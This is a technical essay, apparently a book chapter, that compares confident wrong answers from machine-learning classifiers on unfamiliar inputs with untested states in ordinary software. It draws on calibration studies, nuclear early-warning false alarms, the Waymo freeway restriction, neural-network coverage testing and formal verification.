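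The last condition depends on how people use the score. If operators review every track that scores below 70 per cent, a wrong label at 60 per cent is not a silent failure, but a wrong label at 92.6 per cent is. If they look only at the labels, both are silent.

Some program failures are not silent. A program may crash and stop producing output, raise an exception, as Ariane 5's inertial reference units did, or fail a check that a programmer wrote, such as a test that an altitude is not negative. People or other components can react to these failures, although on Ariane 5 the reaction made matters worse.

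Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write in *Failing Loudly* that we might hope well-designed software would "fire off warnings" at unexpected inputs, whereas machine learning systems tend to fail silently. Programs can also fail silently, as the Mars Polar Lander's software probably did. The program that labels missiles by a written rule would fail silently on the balloon. A balloon climbs very high without reaching orbital speed, so the program would call it a missile, as the classifier does.

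Many programming languages raise an exception by default when an operation has no valid result, such as dividing a whole number by zero or opening a file that does not exist, even if the programmer never thought of the case. A classifier usually raises no such exception, because its steps are mostly multiplications, additions, comparisons and exponentials, which give a result for any ordinary list of numbers of the right length. It produces three logits and a label whether the input is a balloon, random noise or the readings of a broken sensor.

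Engineers can add checks around a classifier, such as one that rejects a negative altitude. But a check like this needs a rule that someone can write down, and there is no simple rule for detecting tracks unlike those in the training data.

The rate of silent failure is hard to estimate for either kind of system. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent. The 19 include all five evaluation failures but none of the four infrastructure failures. The median time to detection across all 36 incidents was 72 hours. The collection covers only incidents with documented harm. It also has no comparison group of ordinary programs, so it cannot show that learned models fail silently more often.

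### Accuracy and calibration under shift

A confidence score is useful as a warning only if it falls when the model is likely to be wrong. Researchers often use the expected calibration error to measure how much scores differ from accuracy. They group a model's answers by confidence score and, for each group, take the difference between the average score and the share of correct answers. They then average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.65 means that scores and accuracy differ by 65 percentage points on average.

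Good calibration does not guarantee a useful warning of errors. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and gives every answer a confidence score of 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help anyone find the wrong answers.

Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a military test of an experimental target-recognition program whose confidence far exceeded its accuracy. The program performed well at first, on data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was now accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success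 Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine summarised the story in *Ukraine defense*, its news digest of 13 December 2021.

Simpson may have meant that the average score was 90 per cent, or that the program was confident about nine answers in ten. Defense One gives no sample size and cites no written report. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test cannot show which change caused the errors. Simpson blamed the training data.

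The study by Lehmann and colleagues is larger and much better documented. They took 16 networks that convert an image into a list of features and trained a simple classifier on top of each, using four collections of satellite and aerial images. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The average accuracy of the 16 models fell as follows:

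| Simulated change | Unaltered images | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Almost every model became more overconfident as its accuracy fell. The expected calibration error averaged less than 0.04 on unaltered images, but ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across models under the heaviest cloud. Cloud at that level covers the whole image, and perhaps nobody could identify the land beneath it. The low accuracy is then understandable, but the models' confidence scores should have fallen too. The researchers simulated the changes to the images and did not retrain the underlying networks, which might have changed the results.

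Under medium cloud, models pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a higher average calibration error (0.40) than general-purpose ones (0.24). The features computed by the satellite models changed less when an image deteriorated, and Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the simple classifier on top therefore received similar numbers and gave similar scores. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis, partly because one model, Panopticon, had similarly stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

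Newer image classifiers do not always become badly overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and on 97 shifted versions of it. The recent models were underconfident on familiar images. On a newer set of photographs, their calibration errors fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' errors rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

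These results agree with those for satellite images. Hekler and colleagues found that shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations of models. The recent models had been underconfident before the shift, so this change partly offset their original error.

Correcting the scores on familiar images can remove this protection. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of ConvNeXt, a recent model, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For EVA, another recent model, it made calibration worse than no correction under the two most severe levels of image corruption.

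In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks to study real changes, such as new hospital scanners and different ways of staining tissue samples. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are already trained on large and varied datasets, were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the data used to correct the confidence scores also helped.

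Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images. Lehmann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they replaced their simple classifier with one based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method with a built-in estimate of uncertainty. The new classifier roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

In all these calibration studies, each image belonged to a class the model could name. Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on images from new classes, where every answer is wrong. A classifier of ten kinds of animals and vehicles averaged 95 per cent confidence on its own test images and 80 per cent on photographs of house numbers. A classifier of handwritten digits averaged 99 per cent on digits and 65 per cent on pictures of clothing. The lower scores carry some information, but a calibrated score would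 be zero, and softmax with ten labels cannot give a top score below 10 per cent.

Those were small networks from 2018, but newer ones have the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, using the confidence score and similar measures to tell familiar images from OOD ones. When they set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed, an average of more than 60 per cent of the OOD images passed too.

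## The argument that the two problems are the same

Softmax scores are peculiar to learned models, but confident wrong answers are not. The classifier and the program with a written rule both label the balloon a missile, and both would do so every time they received the same track. An engineer could argue from such cases that unfamiliar inputs are an old problem:

1. A program and a frozen model, meaning one whose parameters no longer change, are both fixed functions. The same input and stored values always produce the same output.
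2. Both fail through design, not wear. If a component gives a wrong output for some input, it would have done so from the day its developers finished it.
3. For both, a failure rate measured in tests holds only for the operational profile from which the testers drew their inputs.
4. An OOD input is therefore an untested state under another name, and the same remedies apply. Engineers should limit the component to a known domain, test it on inputs in the proportions of actual use, and monitor it for anything else.

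If the argument is sound, decades of experience with software apply directly to learned models, and so do the known limits of testing.

### Support for the premises

Researchers who test learned models borrow the vocabulary of software faults. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, takes a definition of a software bug as an imperfection in a computer program that causes "a discordance between the existing and ...", changing only "computer program" to "machine learning item". It also uses "bug" for any difference between what a learned system does and what it should do, so a wrong label counts as a bug. The bug may come from the training data, the code that trains the model, or the library of algorithms that code uses.

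In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) fit methods for checking learned systems into a traditional engineering lifecycle and recommend no radical change to it. They expect that vehicles with learned components will meet states "they have never experienced before" and will have to act anyway. One reason they give, the enormous number of possible states, applies equally to programs.

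Premise 2 separates these failures from breakdowns. In June 1980 a computer at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, sent out false reports of 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (National Security Archive, 2012) gives the Pentagon's explanation that a failed 46-cent chip had put 2s in place of zeros in a routine message, and that the message was badly designed. A working chip would have sent the zeros. When the classifier mislabels the balloon, no part has failed, and a fresh copy of the model would give the same label.

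Littlewood and Strigini trace design faults to complexity rather than to software itself. They reject the suggestion to build critical functions in hardware instead, because hardware that did an equally complex job might be just as hard to validate. The same reasoning extends to functions learned through training.

Their 1993 paper also states premise 3 most clearly. A program's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment, and the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that testers could not use a program's measured reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Nobody even knew how to describe the "stress" that an environment places on software.

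Nuclear weapon designers can describe the stress on a weak link. Heat is a single quantity, and Donnell's capacitor fails at the same temperature in any fire. Software failures, by contrast, come from what Littlewood and Strigini call "specific, non-obvious combinations of events". Ellis and colleagues similarly worry that a learned model's accuracy on test data can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble the data already collected.

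### A limit on the total failure rate

A short calculation shows how much premise 3 matters. Suppose testers measure a failure probability R on inputs from a certain operational profile. In use, a fraction e of the inputs comes from outside that profile, and the component fails on these novel inputs with probability q. The total failure probability is then

P = (1 − e)R + eq

The tests reveal nothing about q, but no probability can exceed 1. Therefore

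P ≤ (1 − e)R + e

If R is 10⁻⁶ and e is 10⁻³, the limit is about 0.001001, or one in a thousand. Even if engineers removed every failure on familiar inputs, the limit would fall only to 0.001. The calculation is the same for a program, a learned model or an electrical circuit.

The limit describes the worst case. If the component failed on only 1 per cent of novel inputs, the total failure rate would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, but novel inputs would still cause about ten failures for every one on a familiar input. Novel inputs cause most of the failures whenever q, the failure rate on those inputs, is above about one in a thousand.

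Novel inputs matter less if the component is already unreliable on familiar ones. For a classifier that mislabels 5 per cent of familiar inputs, the same e gives a limit of about 5.1 per cent on the overall failure rate, so novel inputs add at most 0.1 percentage points. They can account for most failures only in components with a very low tested failure rate, which nuclear safety requires.

Engineers may also struggle to measure e, the fraction of inputs that are novel. If three million inputs in actual use included no novel ones, Ladkin's rule would support the claim that e is below one in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. But someone has to be able to recognise a novel input, and e can rise suddenly, for example if a neighbouring country starts to launch balloons.

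The formula also requires familiar inputs to keep their relative frequencies and their correct answers. Under concept shift, inputs that still look familiar count towards the first term, but their failure rate is no longer the R that testers measured.

### False alarms from the Moon and the Sun

Two nuclear early-warning systems gave false alarms of this kind decades before modern learned models. The first was the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of American radars that looked for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. On 5 October 1960, a few days after its station at Thule in Greenland began operating, the rising Moon set off an alarm at NORAD. The alarm was at level five, the highest at the time, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official study by the US Air Defense Command.

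The designers had thought about natural sources of false alarms. According to Ray's summary of the Air Force's 1957 requirement, the network had to reject alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The summary does not mention the Moon, whose distance is more than 80 times the search radar's estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles. Wright (2015) concludes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that nobody had considered false alarms from the Moon during the design.

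The Moon became a new input because radars had become more powerful. In an assessment of missile defence, the Pentagon's research and engineering office noted that a radar echo from the Moon had been remarkable only a few years earlier, and that such echoes were now numerous and powerful (DDR&E, 1961). Similarly, Ariane 5's greater speed produced a number too large for Ariane 4's code.

Wright writes that the radar's signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, but gives no source for the figure. Ray records an alarm level but no percentage. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives no percentage either.

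The alarm was not an entirely silent failure by the definition used here, because the system predicted no points of impact. According to Ray, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false for that reason. Wainstein and colleagues say the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and missiles, did the same, though Wright notes that other accounts describe a sense of panic. The Moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, while planners expected a missile's whole flight to last 33 to 46 minutes.

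Engineers soon found a way to keep the Moon's echoes out of the computer. Electrical interference from vehicles and test equipment near the antennas then caused false reports. After that, satellites and their fragments set off alarms at Thule and a second station in Alaska, and engineers installed a fix for the satellites in July 1961. Three sources had caused false alarms in less than a year of operation, and each needed its own repair.

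The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from satellites that watched American missile fields for the infrared glow of a launch. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how a computer algorithm reported one launch and, a few minutes later, several more, enough for a "missile attack" warning. The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. They also looked at the satellite's visual picture, which did not confirm the launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false.

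In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalled that the system had rated the reliability of its alert as "highest". This is one man's memory, and nothing connects the rating to a measured probability, but it suggests that a system without a softmax can also report high confidence in a false alarm.

An official commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) offer an explanation that they call a guess. At the moment of the alarm, a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have led to the Sun. High clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight to the satellite in a burst of infrared that looked like a missile's exhaust.

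The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb more of the unwanted sunlight. If Forden and colleagues are right, this angle reduced that sunlight on most days but made it far stronger when the Sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up, which could happen near the autumn equinox. The system had entered service only in December 1982.

The Soviet Union apparently responded by adding a satellite that viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections. The difference in angle is a reason to expect this to work, but teams who write separate versions of a program have no comparable reason to expect their versions to fail independently.

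The 1983 alarm may have been less dangerous than people usually think. Podvig finds no evidence that higher commanders were ready to accept it as real. If they had, the most serious step they would probably have taken was to issue a preliminary command, which let a launch order pass through the communication system but did not itself order a launch.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars, which use learned models alongside other software, from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident, in which a car tried to pass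 highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the closure and that the cars hit nothing. It also stopped freeway driving elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the cars had used freeways in five areas of the country.

A fleet of driverless cars can have incidents like these and still have a good overall safety record. Suppose the fleet had covered 100 million miles with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A car that entered a closed lane without hitting anyone would not add to the injury crash count. The record would also be an average over all the driving conditions the cars met. If one mile in 100,000 ran past a freeway closure, only about 1,000 of the 100 million miles would show how the cars handle closures.

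Neither the department's reasons nor Waymo's reply identifies a technical cause. A learned model may have misread the cones, a map may have been out of date, or a written rule for choosing a route may have been wrong. It is also unclear whether the closure was an unfamiliar input. The department complained of "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective measures, and Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in the state that year. The case is therefore weak evidence that learned models and programs fail in the same way.

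California responded with the first remedy in premise 4, a limit on the domain. "No freeways" is easy to state and enforce. "No active construction closures" would be closer to the problem, but a car would have to detect a closure to obey that limit.

### Objections

Many learned models do not behave as fixed functions in everyday use. Large language models usually pick each word, or piece of a word, at random according to probabilities that the model computes, so their answers to the same question can vary. Premise 1 still holds if engineers treat the random numbers as part of the input, as they would for a program that uses them. The measured failure rate then covers both the questions and the random numbers, but one correct answer does not show that the model will answer the same question correctly again.

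Continual updating is another difficulty for the argument. Zhang and colleagues note that a learned system's core behaviour can change in response to new data, which is not typical of traditional software. A defender of the argument can count each version as a new component, but must then test each one afresh. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty with repairs to programs. Without strong evidence that a repair introduced no new fault, engineers cannot be confident that the program is even as reliable as before, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make it. If developers retrained a model every night, supporting a claim that its failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million new tests every day.

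A deployed model with frozen parameters does not change, so talk of its "decay" does not contradict premise 2. The inputs or their correct answers have changed, as they did for Ariane 4's code when it flew on Ariane 5. A better objection is to the word "design". The Mars Polar Lander's software lacked an instruction that a programmer could add in one line, but the models that D'Amour and colleagues trained differed on unfamiliar images even though the design decisions behind them were the same. Zhang and colleagues observe that low accuracy typically comes from a combination of the data, the training code and the library, which makes the fault hard to locate. Premise 2 still holds because the failure is present from the end of training, but there may be no single mistake to correct.

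Premise 3 is slightly too strong for both kinds of component. If a new profile only mixes tested conditions in different, known proportions, testers can reweight their results. O'Brien and colleagues did this for a simulated robot, and testers could do the same for a program.

Premise 4 has more serious problems, beginning with its claim that an OOD input is the same as an untested state. An input is OOD if it is unlike the data used to train the model, and untested if it is missing from the data used to check the model. If engineers train a vision model on clear weather and then test it in fog, the foggy images are OOD but tested. An ordinary clear image that appears in neither set is untested but not OOD. In practice, developers often take the training and test examples from one collection, so an input unlike the training examples is usually unlike the test examples as well. But adding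 a balloon to the tests only reveals an error, while adding labelled balloons to the training data may change the model's answers to many other tracks. Adding tests to a program has no such effect, because a program's tests do not determine its behaviour.

The formula for the total failure rate also does not settle whether the two problems are the same. It gives the same limit for every component only because it replaces the unknown q with 1. A program that adds two numbers correctly will probably do so for untested pairs, and a vision model may recognise most of a set of blurred images, but either could fail on every novel input. Two components with the same tested failure rate and the same share of novel inputs can therefore have very different total failure rates. Finding out whether learned models have a higher q than programs requires evidence about how each behaves on inputs outside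 its tests.

The remedies in premise 4 depend on a description of the domain. The Ariane 5 conversion needed a single comparison with 32,767. The early-warning radar needed a list of everything in the sky that could return an echo, and its requirement left out the Moon. So programs, like learned models, can lack a complete description. For the track classifier, simple limits on speed and altitude might not exclude the balloon.

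Testers also need a source of right answers, which software engineers call an oracle. Zhang and colleagues consider the lack of an oracle a particularly severe problem for machine learning, but other software can lack one too. They quote Davis and Weyuker's remark about seemingly untestable programs, that nobody would need to write such a program if the correct answer were already known.

Sometimes the right answer depends on information that the component never receives. In January 1995 a Russian early-warning radar detected a large rocket rising from Norway, and the system apparently raised an alarm. The radar was correct about the rocket, which was much bigger than any launched from that site before, but it was carrying a scientific experiment and Norway had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, which no test of the radar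 would have revealed.

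## Specification, coverage and proof

Software engineers have several ways to limit the danger of untested states, and each of them may be weaker for a learned model. The argument that the learned case is harder has four premises:

1. A specification settles the right output for inputs that nobody has tested. No specification says which arrays of pixels show a missile.
2. A program's structure guides testers towards cases they have missed. A neural network's structure does not.
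3. A proof can cover a program's untested states. Proofs about networks do not reach unfamiliar inputs.
4. Engineers can usually locate a fault in a program and repair it. Retraining a model to remove one error changes its answers elsewhere.

If these premises hold, engineers have fewer ways to deal with an unfamiliar input than with an untested software state, so the two problems are not equivalent.

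### Right answers for untested inputs

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) uses the example of a function that returns the day after a given date. Its specification takes a few lines and covers every date. A tester who has never tried 28 February 2400 can still work out that the next day is the 29th. If the function returns anything else, it has a bug, even if it is right for every other date.

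Nobody can write a specification for finding cancer in radiology images from which a tester could derive the correct answer for a new image. "Report whether the image shows cancer" states only the goal. Kästner, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that developers use machine learning precisely because the rules are unknown or too complex to write down. Labelled examples are at best a partial specification, since they give the answer only for the images they include.

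In the 2020 lecture slides *Model Quality*, Kästner concludes that "a wrong prediction is not necessarily a bug". One wrong answer shows that a date function is faulty, but a cancer model that is right 90 per cent of the time may be useful. Kästner therefore advises against the term "model bug" and prefers to ask how well a model fits its purpose. Zhang and colleagues, however, count every wrong label as a bug.

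Kästner also compares machine learning with requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a system should do. Requirements engineers infer a specification from interviews with users, much as a learning algorithm infers a rule from data. On this view, the trained model takes the place of the specification, and turning it into running code is routine. The hard part is determining whether the model suits its purpose. Engineers must determine the same for a written specification, but they can read it, whereas they often cannot interpret a model.

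The object is a balloon, as anyone who saw it up close would know, so the label "missile" is wrong. Taken literally, the comparison would make that label correct, because the model would be its own standard. Engineers lack only a way to work out the right label from a document before someone has identified the object.

Ordinary software often lacks a good specification too. Kästner acknowledges that comprehensive formal specifications are rare and engineers routinely work from vague or incomplete text. Specifications can also be wrong, as on Ariane 5. Kästner's slides *Risk and Planning for Mistakes* give a simplified account of another case, Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. The designers wanted reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, to work only on the ground, so the software checked whether the wheels were turning. On a wet runway in strong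 wind they were not, and the software overrode the pilot.

After accidents like these, investigators can usually state the missing requirement in a sentence. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's software should have ignored its touchdown sensors above 40 metres. If the input is a track, a sentence may also be enough to distinguish the balloon from a missile, such as "an object that drifts at an altitude of 35 kilometres for ten minutes is not a missile". If the input is an image, nobody knows how to express "a balloon is not a missile" as a condition on pixel values.

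The difficulty therefore comes more from the form of the input than from learning itself. Some learned models have partial specifications. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Engineers do not know the exact answer for every set of sensor readings, but they can require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings are within certain limits. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), which uses automated driving as its example, finds that machine learning models typically lack both requirements and design specifications.

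### Branches and neurons

Testers who cannot try every input can at least track which parts of a program they have run. *Branch coverage* requires every decision in the code to be both true and false at some point during testing. Suppose a program labels an object a missile if three conditions hold: it is above 100 kilometres, it is below orbital speed, and the sensor is working. Two tests are enough for branch coverage, one in which all three conditions hold and one in which the object is too low. Both tests would pass even if the programmer mistakenly wrote "or" between the second and third conditions.

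For software whose failure could be catastrophic, aviation guidance asks for a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself:

| Above 100 km | Below orbital speed | Sensor working | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Missile |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not a missile |
| Yes | No | Yes | Not a missile |
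| Yes | Yes | No | Not a missile |

Each of the last three tests differs from the first in one condition, and the last two would expose the mistaken "or". A decision with n conditions typically needs n + 1 such tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ needed to cover every combination.

A neural network's code contains few such decisions. The same few lines multiply, add and apply the ReLU rule for every unit in every layer, so a single input, whether random noise or a real missile track, runs nearly all of them. The network stores what it has learned in its parameters, which these measures do not cover.

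In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage* as a substitute for code coverage. It is the share of a network's units, or neurons, that at least one test activates. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Pei and colleagues found that ten random test inputs ran all of a network's code but activated no more than about a third of its neurons. Testers could then look for inputs that activated the rest.

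However, a neuron can take part in many different calculations, so seeing it active once reveals little. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) patterns of active and inactive neurons, although many of them may be impossible. Two tests could activate every neuron if each activated a different half. The balloon might then produce a new pattern even though testers had already seen every neuron both on and off.

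Later studies found neuron coverage a poor guide:

- *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) reports the criticism that testers can easily find a set of inputs with 100 per cent coverage.
- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its main finding in its title.
- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of test sets with the number of faults they revealed, and concluded that coverage is "not a good indicator of fault detection".
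- *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly generated tests and retrained models on them. Tests that raised coverage did not produce significantly better models than tests that left it unchanged.

Researchers have tried to improve the measure. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, examine how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed instead of counting single neurons. Tests generated with their measure exposed more varied errors. Another approach measures how far a test input's pattern of activity is from the patterns for the training data, so that unusual inputs count for more. *Black-Box Testing* included one coverage measure of this kind and found no significant correlation with faults for any model or dataset. The variety of the test inputs was a better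 guide to faults. But choosing varied tests from a collection does not test kinds of input that the collection lacks, such as balloons.

Coverage has a similar limitation in ordinary software. If the programmer forgot the sensor condition, the code would have only two conditions, and testers could achieve full MC/DC coverage without ever switching off the sensor.

An uncovered branch is more useful to a tester than an inactive neuron. The tester can read the condition that leads to the branch, construct an input that satisfies it, and look up the correct result. An inactive neuron usually has no readable condition, and an input that activates it may be a meaningless image with no correct label.

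### Describing the operating domain

Testers can also work from a description of the conditions in which a system will operate, known in standards for driverless cars as the operational design domain. It may cover types of road, weather, time of day and kinds of traffic. Engineers use it to choose both training and test data, so if the domain includes rain at night, the tests should cover it.

Ryan and McDermid (2024), safety engineers at the University of York, question this approach in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* People describe the operating domain in terms that matter to them, but a model responds to arrays of numbers. Fog and rain are difficult for human drivers but may not be for the model. Their own example is a picture of street art that a widely used vision model labelled a bus, and a list of difficult driving conditions would probably not have included a painted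 wall.

The operating conditions specified for a physical component match the conditions in which it works. If a part works between two temperatures, a thermometer shows whether it is inside its range. A learned model may fail well inside its specified domain, so Ryan and McDermid warn that testing every listed condition can give false confidence. More data and a more detailed description of the domain would reduce this mismatch but not remove it.

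Ryan and McDermid propose to investigate the trained model itself, find the conditions in which it works, and design safety measures for those in which it does not. This would require translating the model's internal numbers into terms a safety engineer can use, and they do not know how feasible that is.

### Proofs about programs

A proof can cover states that nobody has tried, even infinitely many. In the Sandia talk *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World*, Mayo (2017) uses the example of a thermostat that applies a pulse of heat at regular intervals if an object is below a threshold temperature. The object cools towards room temperature between pulses.

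Suppose a pulse adds 20 degrees, the threshold is 30 degrees above room temperature, and the object loses half of its excess heat between pulses. Within one degree of the threshold, the device may deliver only part of a pulse. An object that starts between 14.5 and 51 degrees above room temperature will then stay in that range forever. There are three cases:

1. Below 29 degrees, the object receives a full pulse. It warms to between 34.5 and 49 degrees, then cools to no less than 17.25.
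2. From 29 to 31 degrees, it may receive anything from no heat to a full pulse. It reaches at most 51 degrees and cools to no less than 14.5.
3. Above 31 degrees, it receives no heat. It cools from at most 51 degrees to no less than 15.5.

In every case the object is still in the range when the next pulse is due, so the same argument applies again. Mayo gives the general form of this proof and a version for the proof checker Coq. Testing could sample only some of the possible temperatures.

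Sandia's engineers use proofs for weapon controls because the controls have what they call "always/never" requirements, meaning that some things must always happen and others must never happen. *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls* (Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues) describes a method called *refinement*, which keeps such proofs manageable. Engineers first draw a very simple model of the controller and prove that it is safe. They then add detail in steps, and at each step they must prove that the more detailed model does nothing the simpler one forbids, so the safety property carries over.

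Suppose the first model of a strong link has two states, locked and unlocked, and only the correct signal changes it from locked to unlocked. The next model might divide "locked" into a separate state for each part of the signal received so far. If a mistake in this model let a wrong signal unlock the link, the proof for that step would fail. Aytac, who works on Sandia's proof software, explains that the last step compares the model with the code, written in C or a language for designing circuits.

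The method suits weapon controls because they are fairly simple. Pollard (2024), in *Building Automated Proofs of Refinement Between State Machines and C*, describes Sandia's systems as relatively simple, with relatively complex requirements and errors that would have very serious consequences. Mayo notes that no algorithm can predict the behaviour of every possible program, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. Engineers who want proofs must therefore design programs they can analyse.

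A proof about software normally assumes that the hardware works, but in an accident it may not. Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette extend such proofs to "out-of-nominal" environments, such as radiation that flips a stored 0 to a 1, in *Leveraging abstraction to establish out-of-nominal safety properties*. A damaged controller can do more things than a working one, so they describe it with a looser model that keeps only the critical safety requirements. If the normal design is a refinement of this looser model, engineers can reuse much of the proof.

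Their example is a turnstile that must stay locked if nobody has inserted a coin. A fault that made it ignore a coin would be a nuisance but not a danger, much as a nuclear weapon may stop working in an accident as long as it stays safe. The researchers compared two circuits for the critical logic and found that one tolerated any single flipped bit in its first 15 layers, while the other could give a wrong output after a single flip even in the first layer. Tests that did not inject faults would not reveal this difference.

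Mayo notes that such proofs cover only the unwanted behaviour a developer has described in advance, and that they hold only for the model of the system, which may leave out something about the real one. A proof for single flipped bits does not apply if a fire melts the chip. Donnell's argument about the capacitor and the strong link, by contrast, covers heat from any source. So even a verified program does not automatically meet the nuclear standard for unforeseen accidents.

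Most programs have no such proof. Kästner writes that formal verification is expensive and is rarely used outside a few critical parts of very important systems, such as operating systems and spacecraft controls. The third premise therefore describes something engineers can do for a program but seldom have done.

### Proofs about networks

Engineers can prove properties of learned models too. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers trained 45 small neural networks to replace a very large table of advice. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to another aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs either "clear of conflict" or advice to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

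In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved several requirements for these networks. One was that the network they checked always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The proof covers every combination of input values in the stated ranges, including those absent from training. For another requirement, they found an input on which a network gave forbidden advice.

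Many verification programs calculate limits on each unit's output. Suppose a ReLU unit computes twice a track's speed minus its height, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If speed is between 0.4 and 0.6 and height is between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the gap between the top two logits is this result minus 0.3, it lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The gap is always positive, so the label is the same for every track in the range. When the limits are too wide to show whether the label can change, the program splits the range into smaller parts and calculates new limits for each.

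These methods are now tested on much larger networks than those of ACAS Xu. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with 3,618 problems about 553 networks. The largest has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. The proofs have a limit like the one Mayo described for programs. Many methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a borderline answer can depend on the software that runs the network.

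A more serious limit is which properties the proofs address. The ACAS Xu requirements cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed because these quantities have a plain meaning and engineers know what a pilot should do. For images, a common requirement is *local robustness*, which means that an image's label must stay the same if the image changes only slightly. One set of problems that Kaulen and colleagues describe uses small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, and each number may rise or fall by one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

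One such proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images (about 10¹⁴⁶⁶) out of 256³⁰⁷² possible images (about 10⁷³⁹⁸). Proofs for 10,000 different photographs would cover at most about one possible image in 10⁵⁹²⁸. Most of the uncovered images are noise that no camera will ever record, but they also include every picture of a balloon that isn't almost identical to one of the 10,000 photographs.

Local robustness also does not show that a label is right. The two models in this set of problems labelled only about 60 and 62 per cent of unaltered images correctly. If engineers proved local robustness around a picture of the balloon, the proof might show that the model labels it a missile under every small change.

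Some researchers try to cover more varied images by attaching a second network that generates them. In an example from Kaulen and colleagues, a network steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator makes the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error and two values for changes in the surroundings. A verification program can then examine whole ranges of these numbers, and the proof covers every image the generator can produce in those ranges. The proof does not cover images of a fallen ladder on the taxiway if the generator never learned to generate one.

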